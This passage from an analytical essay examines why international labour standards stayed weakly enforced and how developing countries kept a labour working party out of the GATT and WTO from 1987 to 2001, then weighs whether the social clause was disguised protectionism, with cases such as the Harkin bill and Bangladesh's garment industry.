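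Elsewhere, ratification seems to change laws more than working life. This is consistent with Davies and Vadlamannati's finding of better laws but worse practices. Peksen and Blanton's *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* (2017) also found no sign that ratification improved practice.

These results may be too pessimistic. Researchers often count violations of union rights from reports by unions, the American government and the ILO's own committees. A state that ratifies a convention gives those committees more to examine, so its recorded violations could rise even if its conduct didn't change. Some governments may also ratify because they are under pressure over a bad record. Both problems are hard to correct for in the data, so it would be rash to conclude that ratification makes governments treat unions worse.

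Child labour allows a cleaner test because the law sets an exact age. If a country enforces a minimum working age of 14, paid work should be rare among 13-year-olds and jump at 14. In *The impact of minimum age of employment regulation on child labor and schooling* (2012), Edmonds and Shrestha looked for such jumps in household data from 59 mostly low-income countries. They found no evidence that any of the countries enforced its general minimum age. Age explained less than 1% of the variation in whether children did paid work, while household characteristics explained 63%. The study tested national laws, not ratification, but the minimum age convention requires states to have such laws, and ratifying it can do little for children if nobody enforces them.

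Since 1964 the ILO's Committee of Experts has recorded about 3,000 cases in which a government changed its law or practice after the committee's comments. The figure shows that many governments respond to criticism, particularly when the remedy is a change in legislation, but not how many would have made the change anyway or whether employers obeyed the new law.

### Is the problem design, information, money or will?

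Much of the weakness is deliberate. Under the ILO's original 1919 constitution, a commission of inquiry could recommend economic measures against a government that failed to meet its obligations, and other members could then take them. The ILO never used this power, and in 1946 its members chose to replace it with the vaguer wording of Article 33, which lists no penalties.

Ratification is also voluntary by design. Governments can vote for ambitious conventions because voting for one does not bind them to it. If it did, or if every breach led to sanctions, the conference would probably adopt weaker standards and fewer states would stay in the organisation.

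Poor information does the most harm in ordinary cases. The experts rely on governments to report their own failings and on unions to correct those reports, which works badly where a government has suppressed the unions. More staff and some power to inspect would help in such cases. In Myanmar, though, the ILO has known the main facts since at least 2023, so better evidence would not have changed the outcome.

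Lack of money is a newer problem, and it is getting worse. The United States, which is supposed to pay 22% of the ILO's budget, owed more than $173 million in November 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *ILO wracked by unprecedented crisis* (2025). Le Poidevin and Farge (2026) report that the debt had reached 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million) by 29 May 2026, including that year's dues. IndustriALL's *ILO Financial Crisis Workers Rights Under Threat* (2026) warns that workers' rights will suffer as member states fall behind on contributions. A shortage of money reduces the help and scrutiny the ILO can offer, and governments willing to improve will feel the loss most. Even with full funding, the ILO could only request action under Article 33.

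Standards are weakly enforced against the worst offenders because most states are unwilling to act. The ILO's conference can recommend severe measures, and some states have imposed trade penalties over labour rights without waiting for it to do so, as the European Union did against Myanmar and Belarus. Most do not, because a sanction costs the state that imposes it, while the benefit goes to workers in another country. States have been stricter about unpaid ILO dues. A member that owes two full years' contributions loses its vote unless the conference accepts that it could not pay, but the ILO's constitution has no such penalty for a member that uses forced labour.

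## How did developing countries keep labour standards out of the WTO?

From 1987 to 1999 the United States formally asked only for a working party, a committee that would study how labour standards affect trade and write a report. Developing countries refused even this because they expected a study to lead to negotiations and then to sanctions. The GATT and then the WTO worked by consensus, so these countries could block the working party.

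### Labour in the first trade treaties

The trade body governments planned after the Second World War would have had a labour rule. Article 7 of the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* (1948) declares that unfair labour conditions, "particularly in production for export, create difficulties in international trade". Each member was to take "appropriate and feasible" action against them in its own territory. The article lists no standards and relates fair conditions to productivity, so a poor country would not have had to match a rich country's wages. Governments could have brought labour disputes to the new organisation, which would have had to consult the ILO. But too few governments ratified the charter for it to take effect.

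That left the GATT of 1947, which says almost nothing about labour. Its one labour provision is an exception that lets a country restrict imports of goods made by prisoners. According to *Common but Differentiated Debates* (1996), this exception apparently exists because many countries already had laws against such imports, which they had passed to protect domestic industry from unfair competition.

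### American requests for a working party

Trade ministers launched the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, at Punta del Este in Uruguay in 1986. The United States tried and failed to put workers' rights on the agenda. In July 1987 it asked the GATT's Council, which ran the organisation between ministerial meetings, for a working party on the issue.

By custom any government could put a subject on the Council's agenda, but this time developing countries objected to the agenda itself. Raghavan (1987), in *Opposition to "Workers Rights" Issue in GATT*, explains why. They believed that rich countries had already "smuggled" services and intellectual property into the GATT by first asking for a study, and they did not want to be caught again. The Council discussed the American paper only after its chairman had declared that this implied no decision on whether the GATT could deal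 with the subject. (Chakravarthi Raghavan later edited SUNS, a newsletter that covered trade talks from the developing countries' side and is one of the fullest records of this dispute.)

In October the United States made a more careful request, set out in GATT's *Relationship of Internationally-Recognized Labour Standards to International Trade* (1987). The working party would examine five subjects: freedom of association, collective bargaining, forced labour, a minimum working age and minimum conditions of work. The United States said it was "not advocating any conclusions", but argued that the GATT already bound its members to the general principles of parts of the Havana Charter, including Article 7.

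The minutes of the GATT Council for November 1987 show that the Nordic countries, New Zealand and Canada supported the request. South Africa, then under apartheid and outside the ILO, also supported it, provided the study covered every country. Nearly twenty other speakers objected or had reservations. Mexico said it would support the same proposal at the ILO, but that a GATT working party would set a dangerous precedent. India pointed out that a GATT panel had already ruled that governments could not invoke the article on the Havana Charter. Cuba noted that the United States had never ratified the charter. Pakistan suspected protectionist motives. Hong Kong remarked that the ILO had told the United States to take the matter to the GATT, and that others at the GATT were now telling it to go to the ILO.

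The American delegate said the proposal was meant to prevent protectionism, because Congress would be more likely to act alone if the GATT ignored the subject. This was probably sincere, but it was also a warning that trade restrictions might follow. The European Community had no objection in principle but thought it would be a mistake to set up a working party against such strong opposition. The chairman found no consensus. In February 1988 the British minister Alan Clark told Parliament that opposition was still widespread (Hansard, 1988).

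In a 1988 trade act, Congress made workers' rights an official American aim in GATT negotiations. The next year, the United States began action against Japan, Brazil and India as unfair traders under "Super 301", an American legal procedure that could lead to trade sanctions. According to SUNS (1989), this convinced developing countries that the United States was acting in bad faith.

In 1990 the United States tried a smaller request. GATT's *Communication from the United States Concerning the Relationship of Internationally-Recognized Labour Standards* (1990) drops the minimum working age and conditions of work, leaving freedom of association, collective bargaining and forced labour. The United States wanted to reassure governments that feared an attack on their comparative advantage, their ability to produce some goods relatively cheaply. Dropping child labour was a large concession, since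 it was the issue most likely to win public sympathy. The concession failed because most opponents objected to any GATT working party on labour standards, whichever standards it covered.

### Marrakesh, 1994

Ministers met in Marrakesh in April 1994 to sign the Uruguay Round agreements. The United States and France wanted the new WTO to take up labour standards. The immediate dispute was whether the ministers' declaration would mention the subject.

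The Rio Group's *Declaração sobre "cláusula social"* (1994), a statement by Latin American governments, opposed any mention of a social clause. It linked Europe's renewed interest in the clause to recession and unemployment there. Europe's exports to Latin America had risen over the previous decade from 12 billion to more than 20 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor), while Latin America's exports to Europe had fallen from 29 billion in 1985 to 19 billion in 1993. These figures made it hard to argue that goods made with cheap Latin American labour were flooding Europe. The group added that its members needed export earnings to pay their foreign debts.

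India's commerce minister saw "no merit whatsoever" in linking labour standards to trade policy (Mukherjee 1994, *Statement by Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*). He did ask the WTO to consider another new subject, the effect of immigration policies on trade, which would have suited a country with many workers willing to go abroad. Hong Kong's trade secretary warned of "protectionists hiding behind the worthy motives of others", according to the South China Morning Post's *Official attacks US bid to put workers' rights into trade deals*.

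The opponents kept labour standards out of the declaration. SUNS (1994) reports that the chairman, Sergio Abreu of Uruguay, noted in his closing remarks that certain delegations attached importance to the subject, but it was one of more than a dozen that ministers had raised. Supporters of environmental rules did much better, since the same meeting agreed to create a WTO committee on trade and the environment.

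The American government could not easily let the matter drop, because federal law (19 USC 3551) required the President to seek a working party on workers' rights in the GATT and then in the WTO.

### Singapore, 1996

WTO ministers held their first conference in Singapore in December 1996. By then President Jacques Chirac had formally committed France to the campaign to bring labour standards into the WTO. The United States had wanted a working group on labour, but WTO Director-General Renato Ruggiero's draft declaration contained only a general statement on the subject. The United States warned that it would reject any declaration without such a statement.

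At a meeting in Geneva on 22 November, many governments told Ruggiero to take the statement out. *More Consultations on Singapore Declaration* (Raghavan, 1996) reports their speeches. Egypt said the new subjects carried "seeds of neo-protectionism". Thailand, speaking for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), said labour standards were not a trade matter. India feared that any mention of them would suggest the WTO had authority over them. Tanzania complained that Ruggiero had included no least developed countries in his smaller consultations, although they made up more than a third of the membership. Several Latin American governments, however, were now willing to accept a statement if no work followed from it.

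A dispute then broke out over whether Michel Hansenne, the ILO's Director-General, should address the conference. The Irish Times' *Poorer countries bar ILO director* reports that he was invited on a Monday and that the invitation was withdrawn the next day after India, Pakistan, Egypt and Malaysia complained. He had been expected to argue for a firmer link between trade and labour conditions. Bill Jordan, head of the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions (ICFTU), called the withdrawal outrageous, according to Business Standard's *Ilo Chief Barred From Speaking At Meet*.

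*SMC, ILO and the Hansene Factor* (Raghavan, 1996) reports a more procedural account from trade officials. Organisations with observer status at the WTO's General Council could speak automatically. The ILO did not have this status, so inviting it required a consensus, and there was none for the ILO or for two UN agencies that also wanted to attend. Both accounts can be true, since a few objections were enough to prevent a consensus. In either case, governments that wanted the ILO to handle labour standards helped prevent its head from speaking about them.

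In Singapore, Ruggiero and the conference chairman, Yeo Cheow Tong, moved the hard bargaining into a group of about 30 members. The United States and France pushed for stronger language on labour. Britain and Australia sided with the developing countries, as did Germany and Switzerland, according to Panagariya. *After Singapore, the battle of interpretations begin*, by Martin Khor, describes how resistance to new subjects softened once Malaysia, until then one of the toughest opponents, began to suggest changes to the texts instead of rejecting them. Khor directed the Third World Network, a campaign group that opposed labour rules in the WTO, so he had no reason to exaggerate the split among developing countries.

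The negotiators also disagreed about where the labour text should go. Pakistan and Egypt wanted it only in the chairman's closing statement, which would carry less weight. India and Malaysia thought it safer in the declaration, where its safeguards would bind the United States too. India and Malaysia prevailed, and the text became paragraph 4 of the declaration.

Accounts differ on what the opponents gave in return. Panagariya says they dropped their resistance to a working group on investment, which the European Union badly wanted. According to the Irish Times' *ILO split on labour standards shakes tradition of consensus*, rich countries softened their position on labour to open markets for their high-tech goods. The outcome fits both accounts, because the conference set up an investment group and a number of members agreed to abolish tariffs on information technology. It is harder to show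 that anyone made an explicit exchange. Malaysia's change of position alone could explain much of the retreat on investment.

### What does paragraph 4 say?

The paragraph has five sentences, which Raghavan (1996) gives in full. Each side could find something in it.

In the first sentence, ministers "renew our commitment" to observing internationally recognised core labour standards. The ICFTU welcomed this as the first time trade ministers had committed the WTO to the standards. But the sentence does not list the standards, set a deadline or provide a penalty.

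The second makes the ILO "the competent body to set and deal with these standards". This was the opponents' main gain, because "deal with" appears to give the ILO enforcement as well. If the text had said only "set", supporters could have argued that the ILO should write the rules and the WTO enforce them. The American negotiator, Charlene Barshefsky, still left some room for the WTO, saying that its members had no desire to define labour standards there but that the subject would always be important in the WTO.

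In the third sentence, ministers say that growth from increased trade helps to promote the standards. They therefore recommend more trade as the remedy, whereas a social clause would have restricted trade.

The fourth sentence rejects the use of labour standards "for protectionist purposes" and says the comparative advantage of low-wage countries "must in no way be put into question". The first half is weaker than it looks because a protectionist purpose is hard to prove. The second half is stronger, but it leaves unclear whether comparative advantage includes savings from banning unions or only low wages. Barshefsky said nobody wanted to question "genuine" comparative advantage, but the text doesn't use that word.

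The last sentence notes that the WTO and ILO secretariats will continue their "existing" collaboration. Developing countries insisted on that word because they feared Ruggiero and Hansenne would start programmes of their own. That collaboration consisted of exchanging information and sending WTO staff to observe some ILO meetings.

The November draft was looser than the final text. According to SUNS's *Declaration by the Singapore Ministerial Conference* (1996), it would have had ministers agree that "protectionist measures should not be used to enforce labour standards". SUNS warned that this wording might permit non-protectionist trade measures. The draft also described how the WTO itself would contribute to labour standards through trade rules and freer trade. The final text kept the praise of freer trade but gave the WTO no role of its own.

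To win over the remaining doubters, Yeo interpreted the paragraph at the closing session as neither putting labour standards on the WTO's agenda nor authorising any new work (Yeo, 1996, *Concluding remarks by H.E. Mr. Yeo Cheow Tong*). Some delegations feared that the WTO might later acquire the power to do such work, and he assured them that the text "will not permit such a development".

Barshefsky replied that this was Yeo's own statement and that only the declaration was binding. Yeo had made her argument easier by telling delegations, when he persuaded them to put the text in the declaration, that a chairman's statement lacked the same political force. Malaysia's trade minister, Rafidah Aziz, nonetheless announced that there would be no more talk of labour standards in the WTO, while her French counterpart, Yves Galland, said that the debate would never go away.

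Yeo was right that the paragraph authorised no work. Any new work would have needed another consensus, but the paragraph didn't stop governments from proposing it again. It immediately shifted the pressure to the ILO. Hansenne said that it was now the ILO's turn to act, according to SUNS (1997), and the ILO adopted its Declaration on fundamental rights 18 months later.

### Seattle, 1999

The United States raised the subject again in January 1999 and made a formal proposal shortly before the next major conference, in Seattle. In the paper, which the WTO (1999) circulated on 1 November, it proposed a working group on trade and labour that would write a report for the following conference. The group's six topics included jobs, social safety nets, child labour, governments that relax their labour laws in export processing zones, and the use of trade incentives to promote core standards, but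 not sanctions. The United States described the proposal as fully consistent with the Singapore declaration.

The conference opened on 30 November amid large protests that included American unions. During the meeting, President Bill Clinton told the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* that he would like to see sanctions for breaches of "any provision of a trade agreement" (quoted in Rao 1999, *Social Clauses*). According to Panagariya, Clinton wanted the working group to define core labour standards, which would then go into every trade agreement.

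For twelve years American negotiators had said they wanted only a study. Foreign Policy In Focus confirms that the United States had never explicitly proposed amending the GATT articles that might have allowed labour sanctions. Clinton had now described the sequence that opponents had predicted in 1987. Some delegations suspected his government of encouraging the protests to put pressure on them, though Rao offers little evidence beyond Barshefsky's stated sympathy for the protesters' demands.

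The conference ended without a declaration. Panagariya thinks Clinton's remark united the major developing countries and "sealed the fate" of the meeting. This probably gives the remark too much weight. Panagariya was a committed opponent of linkage, and the talks had other problems. The United States and the European Union were far apart on farm subsidies. Rich countries wanted to begin negotiations on investment and other new subjects, and a group of developing countries had organised against this months earlier. Khor (2007), in *The "Singapore Issues" in the WTO*, attributes the collapse to the way the meeting was run. Small groups again did the bargaining, and on the last day many developing countries refused to adopt a late draft that they had not helped to write or even seen.

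Any one of these disputes could have prevented agreement. The remark in the interview did the most damage to the working group, because afterwards no American negotiator could credibly promise that a study would not lead to sanctions. The group had little chance even without the remark, since Brazil, Egypt, India and Malaysia had opposed it from the start.

### Doha, 2001

When ministers met in Doha two years later, George W. Bush had replaced Clinton, and his administration had little interest in a WTO labour group. The labour text, reproduced by the Organization of American States, was down to two sentences. Ministers reaffirmed their Singapore declaration and took note of the ILO's work on "the social dimension of globalization", but they did not create a group or ask for a report.

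The harder fight was over investment. In Singapore, developing countries had accepted a group that was only supposed to study the subject. In Doha, the final draft said negotiations "will take place" after the next conference, once members had agreed by explicit consensus on how to conduct them. More than ten developing countries asked for changes, and India refused to accept the declaration as it stood. They settled for a statement by the chairman that talks could not proceed without explicit consensus.

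This makes the refusal to study labour standards look sensible. In five years the investment group had moved from studying the issue to nearly starting negotiations, much as had happened with services and intellectual property in the 1980s. WTO members dropped investment from the round in 2004, but only after another failed conference. They might have dropped labour too after a working group had studied it, but opponents would have had to resist it at every meeting.

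### Why were the opponents in a strong position?

The consensus rule helped the opponents more than the United States. Either side could block a declaration, as the Americans threatened to do before Singapore. But without a declaration the WTO would still have no labour rules, which was what the opponents wanted, so the threat was not very effective against them. Blocking one would also have put at risk other things that the Americans and Europeans hoped to gain.

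The Uruguay Round had also left developing countries with little goodwill. *The Ministerial Conference in Singapore and the Developing Countries* (Vander Stichele, 1996) sets out their complaints. Rich countries had promised to remove their quotas on textile and clothing imports over ten years, which was one of the few clear gains for developing countries. The first stage did almost nothing for their exports, and the United States openly said that any meaningful opening would come only at the end. The costs came sooner, and the UN estimated that running the new intellectual property rules would cost Bangladesh $2 million a year, not counting preparation. Forecasts put the European Union's share of the round's total benefits at 32% and the United States' at 24%, compared with 22.7% for all developing and former communist countries together.

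Given this record, a new condition on exports looked to developing countries like an attempt to take back the one concession that mattered. Raghavan speculated in 1996 that the United States might revive the labour issue around 2005, when the last textile quotas were due to end.

The supporters were divided as well. The European Union (EU) negotiates as a single member in the WTO, but France and Belgium favoured linkage while Britain opposed it. Leon Brittan, the EU's chief trade negotiator, called investment "the top priority", so labour was an obvious issue for him to give up. The United States also had poor credibility, because by 1999 it had ratified only one of the seven older core ILO conventions.

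The developing countries were not fully united either. Argentina had seemed willing to consider a working group in 1987, and the Latin Americans were less firmly opposed than the Asians and Africans in 1996. Similar divisions over investment kept opponents from getting much of what they wanted. They had a larger majority on labour, along with some rich allies, and Khor judged that they did better on it than on any other new subject at Singapore.

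The governments of developing countries did not speak for everyone at home either. The ICFTU campaigned hard to link trade to labour standards, and it had member unions in 126 countries, so many of them were in the South. These unions may not all have agreed with the campaign, but it was not only a project of American and European labour. Rao was wary of American motives, but he also criticised Southern governments for invoking the national interest. He thought they were defending employers who profited from low wages and weak unions, and that this harmed workers.

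The unions were shut out of the WTO, but they were represented at the ILO through its workers' group. In November 1996 that group and some governments that wanted a social clause refused any compromise at the ILO that might weaken their case at the WTO's Singapore conference. As a result, the ILO's discussions of trade and labour standards stalled just as developing countries were insisting that the ILO was the right place to hold them.

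## Was the social clause disguised protectionism?

In September 1999, weeks before the Seattle conference, economists and campaigners from developing countries circulated a statement opposing any link between trade and labour standards. *Enough Is Enough* (Mehta 1999) gives the text. The drafters included the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati, Panagariya and a former foreign secretary of India, and about 100 people signed it.

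The drafters said that some supporters of a social clause were lobbies that wanted to raise costs in developing countries to reduce competition from them, while others were human rights groups that sincerely wanted better working conditions but had chosen the wrong method. The drafters were therefore arguing both that the clause had selfish backers and that it would do harm whoever backed it. These charges need separate answers, because the backers' motives don't determine what effect the clause would have.

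### Who stood to gain?

Some of the social clause's main supporters did compete with the workers they proposed to help. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, included unions whose members made clothes. In June 1990 it asked the US government to withdraw Bangladesh's tariff preferences, partly because of child labour in its garment factories.

The suspicion of protectionism also had a precedent in the early 1950s, when Japan applied to join the GATT and the United States and Britain objected to its low wages, long hours and restrictive union laws. According to Zandvliet's *Trade, investment and labour* (2019), they were much more worried about competition from cheap Japanese labour than about the rights of Japanese workers.

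Panagariya sees the social clause as a new version of this old complaint. He argues that if low standards give poor countries an unfair advantage, then better technology and more capital give rich countries one too, and people in New Delhi would vote for a WTO rule that made rich countries share their technology. Countries gain from trade because they differ, so a difference in costs is not in itself unfair.

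This argument is good for wages but weaker for unions. A country with many workers and little capital will have cheap labour whatever its government does, but its government chooses whether to ban unions. The core standards forbid such a ban and do not set a wage level.

Critics had some reason to doubt that supporters would stop at the core standards. The American law on tariff preferences lists acceptable minimum wages and hours among workers' rights, and the 1987 American request included minimum conditions of work. The American Prospect's *Global Hiring Hall* called for international wage floors as well as a ban on child labour. Even *International Trade and Labor Standards* (Barry and Reddy 2008), a careful defence of linkage, would include a minimally adequate wage, though it would vary by country.

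Higher standards would probably have brought few jobs back to rich countries. Barry and Reddy calculated how far labour costs in poor countries would have to rise before rich countries could make the same goods as cheaply. They cautiously assumed that a product costs only twice as much to make in a rich country. Even then, labour costs across manufacturing would have to rise to at least about 3.5 times their current level. For clothing, they would have to rise to between 2.3 and 3.3 times, depending on the number of production stages. Freedom to form a union is unlikely to raise costs that much. However, the calculation leaves out competition among poor countries, and one that raised its standards alone could still lose orders to another.

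*Core Labor Standards and Competitiveness* goes further and argues that weak core standards raise costs. On that view, calls for sanctions to protect jobs from unfair competition are disguised protectionism.

A protectionist would want a social clause for the tariffs it allows as a penalty, since a tariff helps domestic producers even if better standards abroad would not. A protectionist would therefore prefer a standard that foreigners can't meet, or a judge who never finds that they have met it.

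There is a little evidence on what motivated American politicians. Krueger found that members of Congress whose districts had many unskilled workers were less likely to support a ban on imports made with child labour. Those workers compete most directly with child labour abroad, so a mainly protectionist ban should have appealed most to their representatives. This counts against the simplest version of the protectionism charge, but the finding covers only one kind of bill, and unions can lobby members from any district.

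The backers' motives were probably mixed. *World Trade and Workers Rights*, an article in the Sri Lankan journal Pravada, called Clinton's threat of sanctions a crude bid for votes. But the article, which favoured workers' rights, added that Clinton was at least treating labour as an important constituency. A politician can want union votes and also be right about forced labour, so the backers' motives can't settle whether the clause was protectionist.

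### Did the standards spare rich countries?

Critics also complained that rich countries had chosen standards that poor countries would fail. The signatories of the 1999 statement pointed to sweatshops in the American clothing industry and to migrants working in near-slavery on American farms. Only about 12% of American workers belonged to unions, and the law let employers hire permanent replacements for strikers. Panagariya adds an estimate of more than two million child labour violations a year in the United States, where a business employing adolescents could expect a federal inspection about once every 50 years.

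The signatories also mentioned the death penalty for juveniles, which the United States then still allowed despite a UN treaty on children's rights. They agreed that other countries should not block American goods over it, because abolition was politically difficult. But they said that ending child labour in India or Bangladesh was even harder, and asked why those countries should face sanctions.

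The core standards are not as selective as this suggests. They include union rights, on which the United States was vulnerable, and the ban on forced labour would protect a migrant on a Florida farm as much as a porter in Myanmar. In 1990 American negotiators dropped child labour from their proposal and kept union rights, which is hard to explain if they were trying to spare their own country. The ICFTU, the international union confederation, also published reports on labour standards in each country whose trade policies the WTO was reviewing. Lim notes that the WTO reviewed the European Union, the United States, Japan and Canada about every two years and most other members every four or six, so the reports covered the largest rich economies most often.

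The critics had a stronger case against how rich countries applied the standards. When the United States, Canada and Mexico agreed a labour accord alongside their 1994 free trade agreement, they allowed penalties for failing to enforce laws on child labour, minimum wages and safety, but not for suppressing unions.

The United States had also been inconsistent about withdrawing tariff preferences. In a 1987 review, the AFL-CIO asked the government to act against ten countries. The government acted against Romania, Nicaragua and Paraguay but not South Korea, Taiwan, Guatemala, Haiti or three others. The AFL-CIO accused the Reagan administration of being harder on left-wing governments than on right-wing dictators. This looks more like Cold War politics than protectionism, since a protectionist would have started with South Korea and Taiwan, which exported far more. Still, it shows that a government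 acting as both accuser and judge can use labour standards for purposes other than protecting workers.

Lim reaches the opposite conclusion to the critics. If governments acting alone will use labour standards selfishly, developing countries should want a rule and a judge shared by all countries. By refusing to discuss such a rule, they may have strengthened the protectionists.

The Havana Charter, the failed trade treaty of 1948, took this approach. According to Zandvliet, Uruguay proposed letting each member protect its industries from goods made under substandard conditions, but the negotiators rejected the idea. Under the Charter, a member would have needed the trade organisation's approval to retaliate, and could only have offset its own loss.

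The critics doubted that a common rule would stay neutral. They had seen rich countries use their power to put patent rules into the WTO, and expected them to do the same with labour standards.

### Would sanctions hurt the workers?

Panagariya thinks sanctions over child labour could fail to help working children. If the country doesn't comply, it loses trade and the children keep working. If it does, employers may move children from export work to making goods for the home market, probably for less pay or in worse conditions. Only about 5% of the world's working children were in export industries, so even a perfectly enforced trade ban would leave the other 95% still working.

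T. N. Srinivasan, a Yale economist who signed the 1999 statement, explained that a ban on child labour could harm even the children who stopped working, because poor parents send a child to work only if the family is better off for it. A strict ban without compensation would therefore make some of the poorest families poorer.

Barry and Reddy reply that this may be true of one family acting alone but not of all families together. If one family keeps its daughter out of the factory, it loses her wage and nothing else changes. If every family does so, employers have fewer workers to choose from and may have to pay adults more, perhaps enough for the parents to send her to school. Parents may also give too little weight to a child's future. But how much adult wages would rise is an empirical question, and a family that needs money for food this week can't wait for the increase. Barry and Reddy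 therefore want compensation too.

Srinivasan's argument also applies much better to child labour than to the other core standards. A law that stops managers from sacking union organisers doesn't take a wage away from a family, though workers could lose their jobs if higher pay drove buyers elsewhere.

A country that bans child labour at home gives up the children's output and pays for their schools, but when it demands the same ban abroad, the other country bears those costs. Panagariya cites an estimate that sending all of India's working children to school would cost $12–18 billion a year.

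Rodrik accused such critics of inconsistency, using an example that Panagariya repeats. In the example, an American company needs cheaper components to survive. It can buy them from a sweatshop in Honduras, or it can bring the same Hondurans to a sweatshop on the American side of the Mexican border, with identical pay and conditions. Most economists accept the first option but would not relax American labour law to permit the second. Rodrik thought the general public was more consistent because it objects to both.

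Panagariya answers that the two objections put the cost on different people. If the United States protects the migrants, an American company pays. If it blocks imports from Honduras, Hondurans pay. Americans who wanted to be consistent would offer Honduras the money to improve its factories, which is close to Barry and Reddy's proposal that rich countries share the cost of higher standards. This is a strong argument against sanctions, but it does not refute Rodrik's moral point.

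If labour clauses in trade agreements are disguised protectionism, they should reduce poor countries' exports. In *Are social clauses really just hidden protectionism?* (Social Europe, 2021), the political scientist Damian Raess reports a study that used data on about 450 trade agreements signed since 1990. The study found that in agreements between rich and developing countries, labour clauses increased manufactured exports from developing countries with weak labour protection. Clauses that set up close cooperation between governments accounted for most of the effect. Clauses backed by sanctions had no statistically significant effect, though the estimate was slightly negative. These governments chose to sign, so the result may not predict the effect of a clause imposed on every WTO member.

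### The Harkin bill and Bangladesh

The best-known case was the Child Labor Deterrence Act, usually called the Harkin bill, which Senator Tom Harkin and Congressman George Brown sponsored to keep out goods made by children under 15. It was before Congress in 1991–92 and again in 1993–94, but never passed. As Lim describes it, the US Secretary of Labor would list foreign industries that used child labour to make exports for the American market, and the Treasury would then ban imports from those industries. The bill also urged the President to seek an international ban.

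Under the proposed Child Labor Deterrence Act, the United States would have made the rule, judged the cases and imposed the penalty. Kelleher's *Child Labor Deterrence Act*, a law journal note, concluded that the bill would break American obligations under the GATT by unilaterally dictating other countries' labour standards.

Bangladesh's garment industry depended on American buyers, and its factory owners acted before any vote on the bill. In 1993, according to Panagariya, owners in the capital, Dhaka, dismissed all workers under 16, a year above the bill's age limit. The usual figure for the dismissals, about 50,000 children, is an estimate.

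Where the children went is disputed. Panagariya relies on a newspaper article by Jeremy Seabrook, who reported anecdotal evidence that many ended up in workshops that did not export, selling goods on the street or in prostitution. Such accounts can show that some children were worse off, but not how many, or how many found similar work, stayed at home or went to school. Few probably went to school, because dismissal took income away from their families without providing a school place.

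Other research suggests that trade bans can backfire. Doepke and Zilibotti cite work by Eric Edmonds on the Bangladeshi case and a theoretical argument by Basu and Zarghamee that boycotts and sanctions can increase child labour. If a boycott lowers children's wages, for example, they may have to work longer hours to earn their family the same amount.

In 1995 Bangladesh's garment exporters agreed with the ILO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, on a more careful approach. Factories would keep employing children under 14 until school places were ready, and the children would then receive a small monthly stipend. The threat of an American ban probably helped bring about this agreement, so trade pressure may have done some good. But the case also shows that threatening a ban without a plan for the workers can do harm even if the ban never becomes law.

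### Were there better instruments?

In the 1999 statement, the critics compared linkage to trying to kill two birds with one stone. The economist Jan Tinbergen had shown that a government normally needs at least as many policy instruments as it has targets. The critics concluded that the WTO should liberalise trade and that other bodies, such as the ILO, should raise labour standards. They wanted the ILO to publish a regular review of every member, rich or poor, because they believed exposure would shame governments into improving.

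According to economic theory, a government should correct a problem at its source, so a country with poor labour standards should fix its labour laws and leave trade alone. Bhagwati proposed that rich countries make their own companies follow home-country standards abroad. This would put the cost on rich countries' firms, but the rule would not cover the locally owned factories that supply them.

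Barry and Reddy accept that the ideal policy would be better domestic laws, with subsidies to cover employers' extra costs. They point out that any government could already adopt this policy alone, but that many haven't. Linkage is meant to give those governments a reason to act and, if rich countries contribute, the money to do so. Public criticism works poorly on governments that don't mind it, as the ILO found in Myanmar.

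Opponents of linking trade to labour standards also did little to make the ILO an effective alternative. Many of the governments that had told campaigners to go to the ILO insisted in 1998 that its new Declaration create no complaints procedure.

Panagariya quotes another objection from campaigners. If a repressive government used children to make pirated CDs, the WTO could act to protect the copyright owners, but it would do nothing if the same children were made to produce ordinary goods. Panagariya agrees that this is inconsistent but would fix it by taking intellectual property out of the WTO. WTO members kept it in, and the comparison remained one of the campaigners' best arguments.

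### Weaker standards as a broken trade deal

The trade economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger argued that the WTO could deal with part of the problem without a labour code. In *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions* (2001), they concluded that modest changes to WTO rules would be enough and would give governments more freedom to set their own standards. *It's a Question of Market Access*, by Bagwell, Mavroidis and Staiger, uses an example of two trading countries to explain the reasoning.

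Suppose country A agrees to cut its tariff on shoes, and country B agrees in return to cut its tariff on A's machinery. B's shoe makers increase their annual sales in A from 100,000 pairs to 150,000 (these numbers are invented). A then relaxes the safety rules in its own shoe factories. Their costs fall, they win back customers, and B's sales drop to 130,000. A has kept its tariff promise but has taken back 20,000 of the 50,000 extra sales that B gained in return for its own tariff cut.

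The remedy is a non-violation complaint, a WTO procedure for measures that break no rule but reduce the value of a tariff concession. B would have to show that A relaxed its rules after the deal, that B could not reasonably have expected this, and that B's exporters lost market access as a result. If B won, A could keep its weaker safety rules but cut its shoe tariff further, until B's sales returned to 150,000. A would then gain no trade advantage from weakening its rules.

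Conversely, if A tightened its safety rules and B's sales rose to 170,000, Bagwell and his co-authors would let A raise its tariff enough to bring those sales back to 150,000. A would then have no reason to delay a reform for fear of imports. Barry and Reddy accept the first adjustment but reject this one, which would allow a rich country to raise tariffs whenever it improved its standards.

No government had brought such a complaint over labour standards by 2008, when Bagwell discussed the idea in a commentary in Barry and Reddy's book. Such complaints would also miss many of the worst cases. If a country had already banned unions for decades before a tariff deal, its rules would not have changed after the deal, and its partners could hardly claim that the ban was unexpected.

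The argument also gives little support to tariffs on poor countries' exports. If Honduras lets its shirt factories mistreat workers, shirts become cheaper and American shoppers gain. Honduras has not withdrawn any of the access it gave foreign firms to its own market. An American government could still object on humanitarian rather than commercial grounds, because its citizens care about Honduran workers.

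Bagwell points out that other governments can't easily tell whether such concern is genuine. A protectionist and a humanitarian might both threaten a tariff, but only the humanitarian is likely to offer lower tariffs or money in return for better standards. An offer is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a threat. But Bagwell, drawing on the legal scholar Howard Chang, adds that a government that expects payment for improving its standards may keep them low at first to be paid more.

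The same commercial problem would arise under a minimum AI safety standard if a state promised foreign developers access to its market and then relaxed its testing rules to favour its own. Damage abroad from an untested model would be a different problem, because a further tariff cut or its equivalent could compensate foreign developers for lost sales but would not help the people harmed.

### Five tests for disguised protection

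Motives are mixed and hard to prove, so it makes more sense to judge a trade measure by its design. The debate over the social clause suggests five questions for doing so. They are not a legal standard, and WTO law has its own wording on disguised restrictions.

1. Does compliance remove the barrier? A protectionist wants the tariff to stay, so a sincere rule should say in advance what an exporter must do to be free of it.
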